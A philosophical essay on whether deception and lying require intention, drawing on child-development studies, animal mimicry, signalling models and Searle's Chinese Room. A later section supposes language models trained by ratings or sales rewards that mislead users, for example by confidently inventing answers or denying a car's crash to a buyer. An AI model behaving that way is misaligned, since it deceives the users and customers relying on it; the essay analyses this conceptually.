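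Chisholm and Feehan's account is still more demanding. For them a lie is an assertion, and a speaker who asserts something must believe that the hearer is justified in believing that the speaker intends the hearer to believe that the speaker accepts it. That requires five orders, one each for "believe", "believing", "intends", "believe" and "accepts". Adults may manage this without noticing, but it is hard to believe that a three-year-old can. If three-year-olds tell lies, lying probably requires fewer orders. And if bald-faced liars do not intend to deceive, a person can lie without even a second-order intention, unless making a statement already requires one.

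Dennett knew that higher-order explanations are tempting and that first-order ones often fit the same behaviour. He advised looking for situations in which the explanations predict different things. With Mei, one could let the adult watch her hide the sticker. If she is trying to change what he believes, she should see that saying "blue" is now pointless, whereas a child who has merely learned that "blue" works may go on saying it. Or one could tell her that the next adult is on her side and will share the sticker with her, which gives her a reason to tell him where it really is.

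### When children begin to deceive

In *Small-scale deceit* (1989), Michael Chandler, Anna Fritz and Suzanne Hala tested 50 children between two and a half and five with a hide-and-seek board game. A puppet left inky footprints as it hid treasure in one of several containers, and the children had to stop an adult from finding the treasure. Even the youngest wiped up the footprints, and some laid false trails to empty containers. The researchers concluded that children have a rudimentary theory of mind long before four, contrary to psychologists who thought that younger children could not yet understand false beliefs.

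Beate Sodian and colleagues (1991) disagreed. They used similar games, but also asked whether the children chose their tricks because of what the other person would believe. Two- and three-year-olds needed more prompting to wipe out trails or lay false ones, and rarely anticipated what these tricks would make the other person believe. The three-year-olds also laid misleading trails about as readily for a partner they were supposed to help as for a competitor, while four-year-olds were selective. Dennett recommended this kind of comparison, and the result counts heavily against the generous reading of the earlier one, because a child who misleads her own partner may simply enjoy laying trails.

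Three-year-olds take some account of what others can perceive. In experiments by Melis and colleagues (2010), they were more likely to do something forbidden when an adult couldn't see them, and they tried to keep quiet when she might hear. But a child can know that an adult hasn't seen something without understanding that the adult believes something false about it.

Hide-and-seek games test deception without necessarily testing lies. To study lies, researchers tell a child not to look at a toy, leave the room and ask on their return whether the child peeked. Talwar and Lee (2008), in *Social and Cognitive Correlates of Children's Lying Behavior*, did this with children aged three to eight, most of whom peeked and then denied it. Popular accounts of the study disagree about how many of the peekers denied it. Artful Parent's *Children who start lying around three or four* reports that 82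 per cent of 150 children peeked and that 64 per cent of those denied it, while Trum, writing for McGill University, puts the share who denied it at 74 per cent.

Many of the liars soon gave themselves away. Trum describes a child who says she didn't look, guesses that the toy is a red doggie and, when the researcher asks why, says she saw it. Talwar and Lee found that children who did better on tests of ordinary false belief were more likely to deny having peeked. Children who better understood what one person believes about another person's beliefs, known as second-order belief understanding, were better at keeping their story straight afterwards. *Lying in the Elementary School Years* (Talwar, Gordon and Lee, 2007) had found the same connection among 172 children aged six to eleven who were told not to look up the answer to a trivia question.

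Talwar and Lee suggest that lying develops in stages. Children of two or three start making deliberately false statements without much regard for what the listener thinks. They later tell lies that take the listener's beliefs into account, and later still they learn to keep their lies consistent. Lies of the earliest kind are fairly common. Angela Evans and Kang Lee gave the peeking test to 65 two- and three-year-olds, and according to the British Psychological Society, 80 per cent of them peeked. When asked, about a quarter of the two-year-olds lied about it, as did 90 per cent of the children over 43 months. Of those who lied, 76 per cent then blurted out what the toy was.

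It is hard to tell whether a two-year-old who falsely denies looking at a toy is lying. She remembers looking, so she is probably saying something she believes is false. But she may only have learned that "no" is a good answer when an adult sounds stern. *Young children's emerging ability to make false statements* notes that researchers disagree about children this young. Some have observed that two-year-olds lie frequently at home and that denials of wrongdoing are nearly universal at three, while most laboratory studies find that false statements rise sharply between three and four.

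### Does theory of mind make children lie?

If children start lying at about the age when they begin to understand false beliefs, that understanding may be what makes lying possible. But many abilities emerge at that age, and a correlation between two of them doesn't show that one causes the other (South Carolina Public Radio, 2015). In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding and colleagues (2015) tested whether this understanding leads to lying by training some children in theory of mind.

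The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes how researchers first used the cup game to select 42 three-year-olds who told the truth in all ten rounds, even though they lost the treat each time. The researchers randomly assigned half to lessons about what people think, want and know, and the other half to lessons about physical objects. Afterwards, the children taught about minds began to deceive the adult consistently, while the others were much less inclined to. The difference lasted more than a month. Medical Xpress' *Understanding others' thoughts enables young kids to lie* (2015) adds that it is unknown which part of the training caused the change.

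This is good evidence that teaching children about minds can lead them to lie, but weaker evidence that they need to understand false beliefs in order to lie. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* that the children in the other group also lied more and more over six days of testing, though still less than the trained group. The trained children may have realised only that the adult didn't *know* where the sticker was, and that they needn't tell him. Ding and colleagues also reported in 2018 that training children to deceive in the game improved their theory of mind, so the influence seems to go both ways.

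Gao and colleagues tried a similar experiment with 66 nine- and ten-year-olds who had not told a polite lie when an adult gave them a disappointing present. Four weekly sessions discussing characters' thoughts made them more likely to tell such a lie two weeks later, but the effect was gone after six months. Children that age almost certainly understood false beliefs already, so the training more likely changed how readily they thought about the giver's feelings than whether they were able to lie.

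Another study provides more direct evidence against a special role for understanding false beliefs. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of nearly four. Children who understood that people want different things, or that a person who hasn't looked in a box doesn't know what is inside, went on to lie more. So did children who were better at holding back an impulse. Neither understanding false beliefs nor understanding that people's beliefs can differ predicted the development of lying. However, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, tested 109 children aged three to five and found that those who understood false beliefs told more lies to help someone else.

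Lee and Imuta combined many such studies in a 2021 meta-analysis. Gao and colleagues report that it found a small positive association between theory of mind and lying, about as large for lies that benefit others as for selfish ones. Almost all the studies were correlational.

The size of the correlation between lying and theory of mind doesn't show whether lying requires theory of mind. That depends on whether anyone lies without it. Suppose that 100 children take a test of false belief and 50 pass. If 30 of those who pass and 20 of those who fail tell a lie, the correlation is 0.2. If 4 of those who pass and none of those who fail tell a lie, the correlation is also about 0.2. But in the first case 20 children lie without passing the test, whereas in the second every liar understands false beliefs and most children who could lie don't.

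The two-year-olds who denied peeking seem to have lied without understanding false belief, since hardly any child of that age passes Maxi's test. But someone who thinks lying requires that understanding has two replies. The children may understand false belief but fail the test because they also have to follow a story and resist pointing at the chocolate. Or they may not be lying, because they have no intention about what the adult believes. Experiments can help with the first reply. The second depends on whether a lie requires an intention to deceive, which philosophers have to settle before anyone can say which children lied.

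Training studies have a similar limitation. Learning to read helps many people get better at chess, because they can then study chess books, but people who can't read can still play. Ding and colleagues may have found something that helps children to deceive, or something that human children normally need at that age. Neither would show that every possible creature needs it to deceive. Showing that requires an argument about what deceiving is, and the strongest available is the argument from intention. If Mei is trying to make the adult believe that the sticker is under the blue cup, she must be able to think about his beliefs, however she acquired that ability.

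## Can something deceive without beliefs or intentions?

Male fireflies of the genus *Photinus* flash as they fly over meadows at night. If a female on the ground answers with the right pattern, the male comes down and mates with her. Females of another genus, *Photuris*, sometimes give the same answer and eat the male when he arrives. Almost everyone who writes about these predators calls them deceptive. But the traditional definition requires a deceiver to intend to cause a false belief, and it is hard to credit a firefly with intentions about what other fireflies believe.

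Biologists may be using the word "deception" loosely, as people do when they say their eyes deceived them. But the predator differs from a moonlit puddle that a male firefly mistakes for an answering female. The puddle misleads him by chance, whereas predators mislead males night after night because it gets them food. Anyone who thinks there can be deception without intention has to explain this difference without appealing to intention.

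### Benefit instead of intention

Most biologists define deception by who benefits. For William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki (2005), deception requires a misleading signal and a receiver who responds to it in a way that benefits the signaller. The puddle doesn't meet this definition, because it gains nothing from the male's mistake. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, point out that the definition doesn't require the receiver to lose anything. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, explain that benefit can replace intention because natural selection favours animals that gain by sending misleading signals, so the receivers' errors are not accidental.

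The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a definition that would apply even to bacteria, so in his book *Signals* (2010) he replaced beliefs with probabilities. In his models, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who can't observe the state chooses what to do. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state *q* is

*I*(*m*, *q*) = log₂ [ P(*q* | *m*) / P(*q*) ]

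where P(*q*) is the probability of the state before the signal and P(*q* | *m*) is its probability given the signal. If the signal makes no difference to the probability, the information is zero. If it doubles the probability, the information is 1 bit, and if it halves the probability, the information is −1.

Skyrms calls a signal misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of some other state. He calls it deception if senders send it systematically and benefit at the receiver's expense. He measures benefit and loss by comparing what each party gets with what they would have got if the receiver had known the actual state.

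### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A male firefly comes to a site that holds a mate with probability 0.2, a predator with probability 0.1 and nothing with probability 0.7. Mates always flash, and predators flash half the time. Out of 100 such sites, 20 have a flashing mate and 5 have a flashing predator, so 80 per cent of flashes come from mates and 20 per cent from predators. The male gains 1 if he approaches a mate, loses 3 if he approaches a predator, and neither gains nor loses at an empty site. On average he gains 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by approaching a flash. Males who ignored flashes would therefore do worse, even though some flashes come from predators.

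If predators always flash, 30 of every 100 sites have a flash, and only 20 of those have a mate. Approaching a flash then loses a third of a point on average.

| | Before any flash | After a flash, if predators flash half the time | After a flash, if predators always flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mate | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2/3 |
| Chance of a predator | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/3 |
| Chance of nothing | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
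| Average payoff from approaching | −0.1 | 0.2 | −1/3 |

When predators flash more than two thirds of the time, males do better by staying away, and once they stay away the predators gain nothing by flashing. Peter Godfrey-Smith has argued that deception always undermines itself like this if it becomes common enough.

Now suppose a predator flashes at a site, in a population where predators flash half the time. The flash raises the probability of a mate from 0.2 to 0.8, so it carries 2 bits of information about a mate. There is no mate, so the flash is misinformation. Predators send it systematically and eat the males, so Skyrms's definition correctly counts it as deception. But the flash also doubles the probability of a predator, so it carries 1 bit of accurate information about the predator that is there.

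### When the probability of the truth goes up

A signal can mislead a receiver even when it raises the probability that he gives to the true state. An online essay, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, shows this with a similar story about fireflies. When the first predator copies the mating flash, males still treat it as proof of a mate. The probability they give to a predator falls to zero, so the flash misleads them. Over many generations the males adapt, and a flash comes to mean "mate or predator" to them. The predator's flash now raises the probability they give to a predator, as in the worked example. If misleading signals had to lower the probability of the true state, this flash would no longer count as deceptive, although predators still use it to lure and eat males looking for mates.

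Fallis and Lewis once accepted this conclusion. The essay quotes them as saying that the predator's signal seems deceptive but isn't. A reader's comment below the essay gives a reason to resist the conclusion. Suppose you are looking for something that is equally likely to be north, south, east or west of you, and you ask a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction. It is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". You now give south a probability of two thirds and north one third. The witness has raised your probability for the truth from a quarter to a third, but you will walk the wrong way, and he has surely deceived you.

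Skyrms's definition classifies the hostile witness correctly, because it also counts raising the probability of a false state as misinformation. But this makes misinformation very common. In the worked example, even an honest mate's flash is misinformation, because it raises the probability of a predator from 0.1 to 0.2. Skyrms can say that the flash isn't deceptive, since the male loses nothing by approaching her. But this relies on the condition about benefit and loss, which doesn't exclude all honest signals.

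Fallis and Lewis illustrate one of Skyrms's own games with an imaginary species. A third of the females are terrestrial, a third amphibious and a third aquatic. Terrestrial and amphibious females send one signal and aquatic females send another. When a male gets the shared signal, his best policy is to take the female to the beach. If she is amphibious, her payoff is 10 and his is 8. Had he known she was amphibious, he would have taken her to the water, where her payoff would be 2 and his would be 10. The signal has raised the probability that she is terrestrial from a third to a half, and she has gained while he has lost, so on Skyrms's definition she has deceived him. But her signal amounts to "I am terrestrial or amphibious", which is true, and he draws no false conclusion from it. She has withheld information, like a seller who won't say what he paid for a house. Martínez, in *Deception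 as Cooperation*, makes the related objection that perfectly cooperative signalling can count as deceptive on theories like Skyrms's.

Probabilities alone don't seem to distinguish half-truths from falsehoods. One remedy is to give signals content that can be true or false. Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett proposed in 2019 that a signal's content comes from situations where sender and receiver have a common interest. Males looking for mates and the mates themselves both want the males to succeed, so the flash means "there is a mate here", and it is false when a predator sends it. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis also offer an account of content on which a mimic does mislead its victim.

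### Function instead of benefit

Artiga and Paternotte also think that the definitions based on benefit are wrong because some deception involves no signal. A cichlid fish from Lake Malawi plays dead until small scavengers come close, and then attacks them. Signals usually evolve because receivers have evolved to respond to them, but scavengers have not evolved to respond to fish that play dead.

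Deceivers also don't have to benefit. People tell lies that help the hearer but leave themselves somewhat worse off, and they sometimes spread damaging rumours even though it makes them look like gossips. Artiga and Paternotte found no animals that harm themselves by deceiving, so they made up an example. In a group of monkeys that has an alarm call for one predator, a few become able to spot a different predator and use the old call for it. The others flee in a way that suits the wrong danger but is still better than staying put, and the caller attracts the predator's attention. Fallis and Lewis reply that if such behaviour evolved because it saved the caller's relatives, then the caller's genes benefited. That reply is reasonable for monkeys but doesn't help with people, and Fallis and Lewis concede that a framework of costs and benefits may not capture every case of human deception.

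Artiga and Paternotte use function instead. The function of a thing, in their sense, is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so only pumping is a function. With an artefact such as a screwdriver, the explanation is usually what its designer intended it for. They define deception as follows. Something is deceptive if and only if

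- it has the function of causing a misinformative state, or of stopping somebody from acquiring a particular piece of information; and
- it does in fact cause a misinformative state.

*Photuris* females flash the *Photinus* pattern because flashing it made *Photinus* males respond as if to a mate, so the flash has the function of misinforming them. A capuchin monkey that mistakes a branch for a predator and gives an alarm call also misinforms its neighbours. But capuchins have alarm calls because the calls were accurate often enough, so this call is an error, not deception. It differs from the calls some capuchins give when there is no predator, to scare dominant monkeys away from food. Bill Clinton's denial that he had had sexual relations with "that woman" also had the function of misinforming people, because he intended it to. On this account, intention matters only as one way a thing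 can get a function.

A function that comes from natural selection takes time to acquire, so the first *Photuris* female to produce the *Photinus* pattern, through some chance mutation, was not deceiving the male she ate, although her descendants did deceive their prey. This sounds odd, because the first male was misled and eaten just as later ones were. Artiga and Paternotte have to accept it, since only history distinguishes the predator from the puddle. They also face the worry that deceptive traits never last long enough to acquire functions, because deceivers and their victims are in an arms race. They reply that recent history is enough. Some male scorpion flies, for example, imitate females to get insects from other males. The trick hasn't spread to every male, and may never, but nobody doubts that it is an adaptation.

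### What is a misinformative state?

A more serious difficulty is that Artiga and Paternotte didn't define "misinformative state", and Jonathan Birch (2019) and Fallis and Lewis (2021) objected that the available definitions don't work. If it means a false belief, and insects have no beliefs, then nothing can deceive an insect. If it means a higher probability for a false state, as Skyrms would say, the definition again faces the problem of half-truths. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant. The sight of a monarch raises the probability of a viceroy, but a monarch isn't deceiving a bird by looking like a monarch.

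Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, reply that a misinformative state is a false representation, where a representation is any inner state that is about something and can be accurate or inaccurate. They also argue that deception is a kind of mimicry, rather than the reverse, as most people think. On their definition, a trait deceptively mimics another if its function is to cause, by partly copying the other trait, the same representation that trait would cause, but a false one. A stick insect, for example, makes a bird represent a twig where there is none. The function of the viceroy's colours is instead to make birds treat the two bad-tasting species alike. This only hides which species the bird is looking at, and Artiga and Paternotte now say that hiding the truth is not enough for deception.

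A lie is also an imitation, in this case of what an honest speaker would say. The liar's sentence may be new, so there may be no original to copy, but Artiga and Paternotte think that this happens in nature too. One moth caterpillar looks like a snake, but not like any particular species of snake.

The reply works only if the male firefly's inner state has the content "mate" and not "mate or predator", since the second would be true. Artiga and Paternotte leave this question to a theory of representation, and mention theories on which an inner state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. Their definition of deception therefore still requires mental states, but in the victim instead of the deceiver. If bacteria represent nothing, they can't deceive each other. This matters much less when the victim is a person buying a car, because the buyer certainly has beliefs and it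 is easy to identify which of them is false.

### People who deceive without meaning to

Vladimir Krstić proposed in 2024 that behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead, whoever or whatever is behaving. He therefore rejects the view that people, unlike fireflies, deceive only by intending to. *Deception and Self-Deception* (Krstić 2025) develops this analysis and separates the function of a behaviour from its result. A heart's function is to beat, and the result is that blood circulates. When a hog-nosed snake plays dead, the function is to mislead, and the result is that predators go away. If a swindler tells you that an uncle in Nigeria has left you a fortune, the function of his story is to make you believe it, and the result is that he gets ten dollars for the "transfer fee". If you saw through the story but gave him the money out of pity, he would get the result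 without having deceived you.

Krstić thinks people sometimes intend the result without knowing the function. His best example is from Renaissance Venice, where women used an extract of deadly nightshade to widen their pupils because wide pupils were fashionable. Modern studies have found that people's pupils widen when they look at somebody sexually attractive, and that many people are drawn to wide pupils in women. If so, the extract worked by giving a false impression that the woman was aroused. The women couldn't have intended that, since nobody knew about the link between pupils and arousal, and they simply thought wide pupils were pretty. Krstić compares them to the predatory fireflies, which flash because food comes down when they do.

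Krstić still distinguishes deceiving people from merely misleading them, but he draws the line in a different place. The philosopher Alfred Mele once told his son that some keys were on his desk, wrongly believing that they were, and later wrote that he had deceived his son unintentionally. Krstić says that Mele misled his son by mistake, because the remark had the function of informing the boy and failed to do so. Krstić also distinguishes mistakes from accidents, with an example from J. L. Austin. I shoot your donkey by mistake if I think it is mine, and by accident if I aim at my own donkey but it moves as I fire and I hit yours. On Krstić's view, a person can mislead somebody in either way without deceiving them. So he would agree with Carson and Saul that Steffi only misled Paul about the talk on "Lewis and the Christians", but he disagrees with them about the women in Venice.

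It isn't clear that Krstić is right about the women. Many people would say that they misled their admirers at most, and some would deny even that, because a man can find a face beautiful without forming any belief about arousal. Krstić answers the charge that he is assuming his own theory by pointing out that the main theories of animal deception would also count these women as deceivers. But that will persuade only people who already think one theory should cover both animals and people. A philosopher who reserves the word "deceive" for intentional cases loses very little, as long as she has another word for misleading behaviour that persists because it misleads. Such behaviour is different from an honest mistake, whatever people call it, and the distinction applies even to things that have no intentions.

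### Can software have the function of misleading?

Software can get functions from its designers, as a screwdriver does. If a programmer writes a rule to make users believe something false, the rule has the function of misleading them, even if nothing in the program represents that aim.

Language models are a harder case because nobody writes their rules. But Krstić relies on Justin Garson's theory that things can also get functions from processes comparable to natural selection. Training may be such a process, since it makes some replies more likely than others. It adjusts one network instead of selecting among a population of organisms, but trial-and-error learning also changes a single animal, and it seems natural to say that a trick a dog learns for biscuits has the function of getting biscuits.

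Training gives a reply the function of misleading only if the reply became more likely *because* it misled somebody. While a model is only learning to predict existing text, whether a reader believes its output doesn't affect the training. If the model says that bats are blind, it does so because that falsehood is common in the text, and this is an error, like the capuchin's mistaken alarm.

Human ratings can give a model a tendency whose function is partly to mislead. Suppose a rater asks whether a restaurant is open on Mondays and sees two replies. One falsely says that it is, and the other says that the model can't tell. The rater believes the first, finds it more helpful and prefers it. If developers reward many replies like this, the model will tend to make confident claims without any basis, partly because raters believed such claims. Misleading people is then part of the tendency's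 function, because raters approved of replies that misled them. But if raters preferred the confident replies because they were shorter, the tendency has no such function, even though the model writes exactly the same things.

It is often hard to tell what training has selected. The model may never have produced a particular false sentence before, so the sentence can only inherit a function from some more general tendency. That tendency might be to say what pleases people, which sometimes misleads them and usually doesn't. A functional account gives no definite answer about whether the sentence is deceptive unless we know how much of the tendency's success came from raters' false beliefs. One test would be to show some raters the facts. If they reward the false replies as much as the other raters do, belief in the falsehoods doesn't explain the rewards.

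### The car programs again

The dealer's three programs print the same false denial, but the functional account classifies them by their histories.

Program A prints the denial about every car. If the dealer installed it to make buyers of damaged cars believe the cars were undamaged, its output has the function of misleading, and it deceives them. But suppose he installed it when he sold only new cars, and forgot about it when he started selling used ones. The code and the buyer's false belief are the same, but the false denial is now a mistake. The dealer may have been negligent, but he hasn't deceived anyone.

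Program B checks the record and denies any crash it finds. It is the clearest case of deception, since it is hard to see why anyone would write such a rule except to hide crashes from buyers. But a programmer who meant to report crashes could have written it by accidentally swapping two lines.

With Program C, the language model, the dealer asked only for a sale. If the model denied the crash because advertisements for used cars usually say that the car has had no accidents, the denial misled the buyer, but that was not its function. If a company had trained the model by rewarding completed sales, and denials earned rewards because buyers believed them, the denial would be deceptive even if nobody at the company intended or noticed this. The dealer could also make the model deceptive himself by trying ten sets of instructions and keeping the one that sells the most cars. If that set sells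 the most because it leads the model to deny crashes, he has kept it for an effect that depends on misleading people, even if he never reads a conversation. He is then in much the same position as the women in Venice.

On a functional account, then, computer programs can deceive people, and probably some do, though nobody can establish this from a single false reply. Artiga and Paternotte define deceptive states, and Krstić defines deceptive behaviour and traits, which leaves open who or what the deceiver is. A plastic owl on a roof has the function of making pigeons think there is an owl, but most people would say that the householder, not the owl, is deceiving the pigeons. The same goes for Program A. It is less obvious for Program C after training on sales, because there may be no person who meant the denial to deceive, as the householder meant the owl to. There is no such person in the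 firefly's case either, and people are happy to call her the deceiver.

### Judging generative AI without intention

Judith Simon, who teaches ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg, thinks people should ignore intention when they judge generative AI. In *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception*, on the Blog of the APA, she describes four ways it deceives people. They may mistake a chatbot for a human, credit it with empathy or understanding, believe fake pictures and articles made with generative AI, or think the software is retrieving existing information when it is generating something new.

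She gives three reasons for counting all of these as deception, whether or not anyone intended them. The harm is the same either way, outsiders often can't find out what was intended, and a definition that doesn't require intention makes it easier to hold developers responsible. She compares this to discrimination law, where one doctrine requires that an employer meant to treat a group worse and another requires only that a practice had a worse effect on the group. The second makes it easier for workers to sue, and she thinks powerful companies should face a similar standard for deception.

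Simon's reasons support holding companies responsible for more than what they intend, but they don't show that unintended harm is deception. A company whose brakes fail is liable for the crash without the crash counting as an attack. She concedes that her definition blurs the difference between being deceived and making a mistake. A functional account would keep that difference without requiring intention. It would also cover less than she wants, because it would not count a chatbot that invents a reference through a plain error as deceiving anyone. And a company's training records may be as hard for an outsider to get at as its intentions, although records can at least be examined if they are released.

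### Why this is still not lying

A thing can have the function of misleading without taking anything to be true or false, so functional accounts of deception apply to fireflies and stick insects. Lying also requires a statement and, on the traditional definition, disbelief in it. The predatory firefly doesn't disbelieve what her flash conveys to the male. Carson's weaker condition requires only a lack of belief, but the firefly still hasn't stated anything.

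Like the dying woman's doctor, a double bluffer deceives by telling the truth, as Artiga and Paternotte point out. If I believe a road is dangerous and know that you distrust me, I can tell you it is dangerous so that you will think it is safe. My remark has the function of misleading you, but it isn't a lie on the traditional definition. So proving that Program C's denial had the function of misleading buyers would not answer the sceptic's argument about lying, which concerns whether a program can take the denial to be false. The dealer could mislead buyers in the same way by teaching a parrot to say "This car has had no accidents" whenever he rattles his keys. Buyers who believed the parrot would be wrong to call it a liar, though they could rightly feel cheated.

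## Why might a system that only manipulates symbols be unable to lie?

The dealer's parrot isn't a liar, because it has no idea what its words mean. The American philosopher John Searle thought that a computer that merely runs a program doesn't understand its words either. His best-known argument, the Chinese Room, is about understanding in general, not lying. If it works, though, it supports the two premises about symbols in the argument that a program cannot lie. The first is that a program only manipulates symbols by their form, and the second is that doing so isn't enough to grasp what they mean.

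### The man in the room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) was responding to software that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger answer no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it contained general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story. Searle called their position strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program really has a mind. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

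To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and isn't sure he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols in one batch to those in another. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes, and he follows them to work out which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, or that they call the symbols he hands back answers and the rules the program.

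Now suppose the programmers get so good at writing rules, and Searle so good at following them, that nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those questions just as well. But he understands the English stories, and he doesn't even know that the Chinese ones mention hamburgers. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so running the program isn't enough for understanding it.

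### From the room to all programs

In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) turned this into a short derivation, given here in slightly plainer words:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.

So programs neither amount to minds nor guarantee them.

Any program, like Program B, runs the same way whatever its symbols stand for, and it can run on a computer made of almost anything. Thoughts are different because they are about things. Someone who believes it is raining has a belief about the weather and can express the same belief in English or Chinese, so Searle thinks no particular shape or pattern of symbols defines it.

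The argument relies most heavily on its third premise. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, philosophers usually take the story about the room as support for this premise, since the man has the syntax without the semantics. But Searle also calls the premise true by definition, at least "at one level". In that case, the story only illustrates it. Otherwise, one man's failure to understand Chinese is rather weak evidence about every possible program. In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer (2009) objects that Searle never proves the premise, and many critics reply that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't.

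Searle's conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He denied that anything thinks *just because* it runs the right program. He applied this to neural networks too, because an ordinary computer can do the same computations one step at a time. But he accepted that machines can think, because he regarded brains as machines. He also agreed that computers can think, in the trivial sense that one can describe a brain as running some program. He left open whether engineers could build a thinking machine out of silicon. It would need whatever powers enable brains to cause thoughts, but it wouldn't have to work in the same way, just as an electric motor can drive a car as fast as a petrol engine if it matches the engine's power.

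The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a version that shows the same limit. In this version, if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run any such program without thereby coming to understand Chinese, so strong AI is false. The word "thereby" matters because a Chinese speaker could follow the rules in the room and understand every symbol, but only because she had already learned Chinese.

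### What an assertion expresses

Searle didn't apply the Chinese Room to lying, but he had already developed a theory of speech acts, which are things people do by saying something, such as asserting, requesting and promising. *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (Searle, 1975) classifies them partly by the mental state each expresses, such as a belief for an assertion or a want for a request. Searle's sincerity condition for each act is that the speaker has the state it expresses, so someone who asserts that it is raining is sincere only if she believes that it is.

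People can express beliefs they don't have. A man who promises to repay a loan without intending to has still made a promise, and his creditor can hold him to it. Similarly, a dealer who says a car has had no accidents has asserted this and expressed a belief in it, even if he knows about the crash. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle describes a lie as a speech act that expresses a state the speaker lacks. This is closer to Carson's weaker condition than to the traditional definition, because it only requires the speaker to lack the belief.

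On Searle's account, a liar expresses a belief he doesn't have. A computer without beliefs would lack the belief, but it wouldn't express one merely by printing words. Searle gives an example at the end of the 1990 article, which MIT's *Is the brain's mind a computer program?* (2015) reprints in part. He could program his computer to print "I love you, Suzy". The computer wouldn't love Suzy, but in Searle's view that wouldn't make the message insincere, because a computer isn't the kind of thing that has feelings. The message is like a valentine on a shop rack, which is neither sincere nor insincere until somebody sends it.

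An older example of Searle's shows what he thinks expressing something requires. During the Second World War, Italian troops capture an American soldier, who wants them to believe he is a German officer. The only German he remembers is a line of Goethe he learned at school, about the land where the lemon trees bloom. He recites it, hoping the Italians don't know German either. He is trying to deceive them, but he hasn't said he is a German officer, because the sentence doesn't mean that. For Searle, a speaker who means a sentence literally intends to convey what it says through its conventional meaning. The soldier's trick works only if his captors don't know that meaning.

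### A room that denies anyone is inside

Suppose the programmers change the rule book. Someone outside passes in a slip asking, in Chinese, whether anyone is in the room. The man follows the new rules and passes back a slip with the symbols 里面没有人, which mean "There is nobody in here." The people outside conclude they have been writing to an automatic machine.

The man has much of what a liar needs. He believes somebody is in the room, because he is in it, and the sentence on the slip contradicts this belief. He may even want the people outside to think the room is empty. But he isn't lying, because he has no idea that the symbols are about who is in the room.

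If the question came in English and he answered "No", he would be lying, because he would understand the answer, know it was false, and intend the people outside to believe it. If he then smelled smoke, he could change his English answer to "Yes, let me out!", but in Chinese he would go on denying that anyone was there for as long as he followed the rules. His beliefs and wishes don't affect which Chinese symbols he chooses, because he can't tell which symbols would express them.

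The man can't connect the symbols with what he believes and wants. On Searle's view, a program doesn't understand the symbols either, and it also has no beliefs or wishes to connect them with. The story alone doesn't show that a program lacks beliefs and wishes, since the man has them. That conclusion depends on Searle's general claim that running a program isn't enough to have a mind.

But part of the argument doesn't need this general claim. Suppose Li, who reads Chinese, takes the man's place. She follows the same rules and passes out the same slip, but she knows what it means and hopes that the people outside will believe it. Li is lying and the man isn't, although both run the same program, so the program doesn't determine whether the person running it is lying. Someone who thinks that the room as a whole understands Chinese could still say that the room lies both times. The room would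 then be a liar separate from Li, and it would be lying even when the man didn't know that anyone was.

### Can someone lie without understanding the lie?

A person can probably lie with a sentence they don't understand. Suppose that, just before the man passes out the slip, a programmer tells him in English, "What's written on that is false, but I want them to believe it." The man is happy to help, so he passes out the slip and hopes they will believe it, still without knowing what it is about.

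He now believes the statement is false, as the traditional definition requires. He is like a witness who signs a statement in a language he can't read after his lawyer has told him it is false. If the witness were accused of lying, "I couldn't read it" would be a weak defence. Chisholm and Feehan might say the witness hasn't stated anything, because there is no particular proposition that he believes the words express. But many people would still call him a liar, and it would be odd if he could avoid being one just by not asking for a translation.

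The man takes the sentence on the slip to be false on the programmer's word, without grasping what it means, so he is a counterexample to the premise that taking something to be false requires grasping its meaning. But the sceptic can replace that premise with a weaker one, that something that understood nothing at all could not take anything to be false, even on somebody else's word. The man is not a counterexample to this premise, because he understands the programmer's English, what it is for a statement to be false, and that people often believe what they read.

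Searle's claim about programs is strong enough for the weaker premise. He says that he understands French less well than English, and German less well than French, but that a programmed computer understands nothing. If he is right, a computer can't lie merely by running a program. If a program could give a computer even a little understanding, such as a grasp of the difference between true and false sentences, the inference from "does not understand" to "cannot lie" would fail. The computer might then lie in the way the man does when he takes the programmer's word for it.

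The inference does not rule out lies by machines with the causal powers of a brain, such as people. It also does not rule out functional deception. A room that denies having anyone inside could still deceive visitors the way a predatory firefly deceives its prey.

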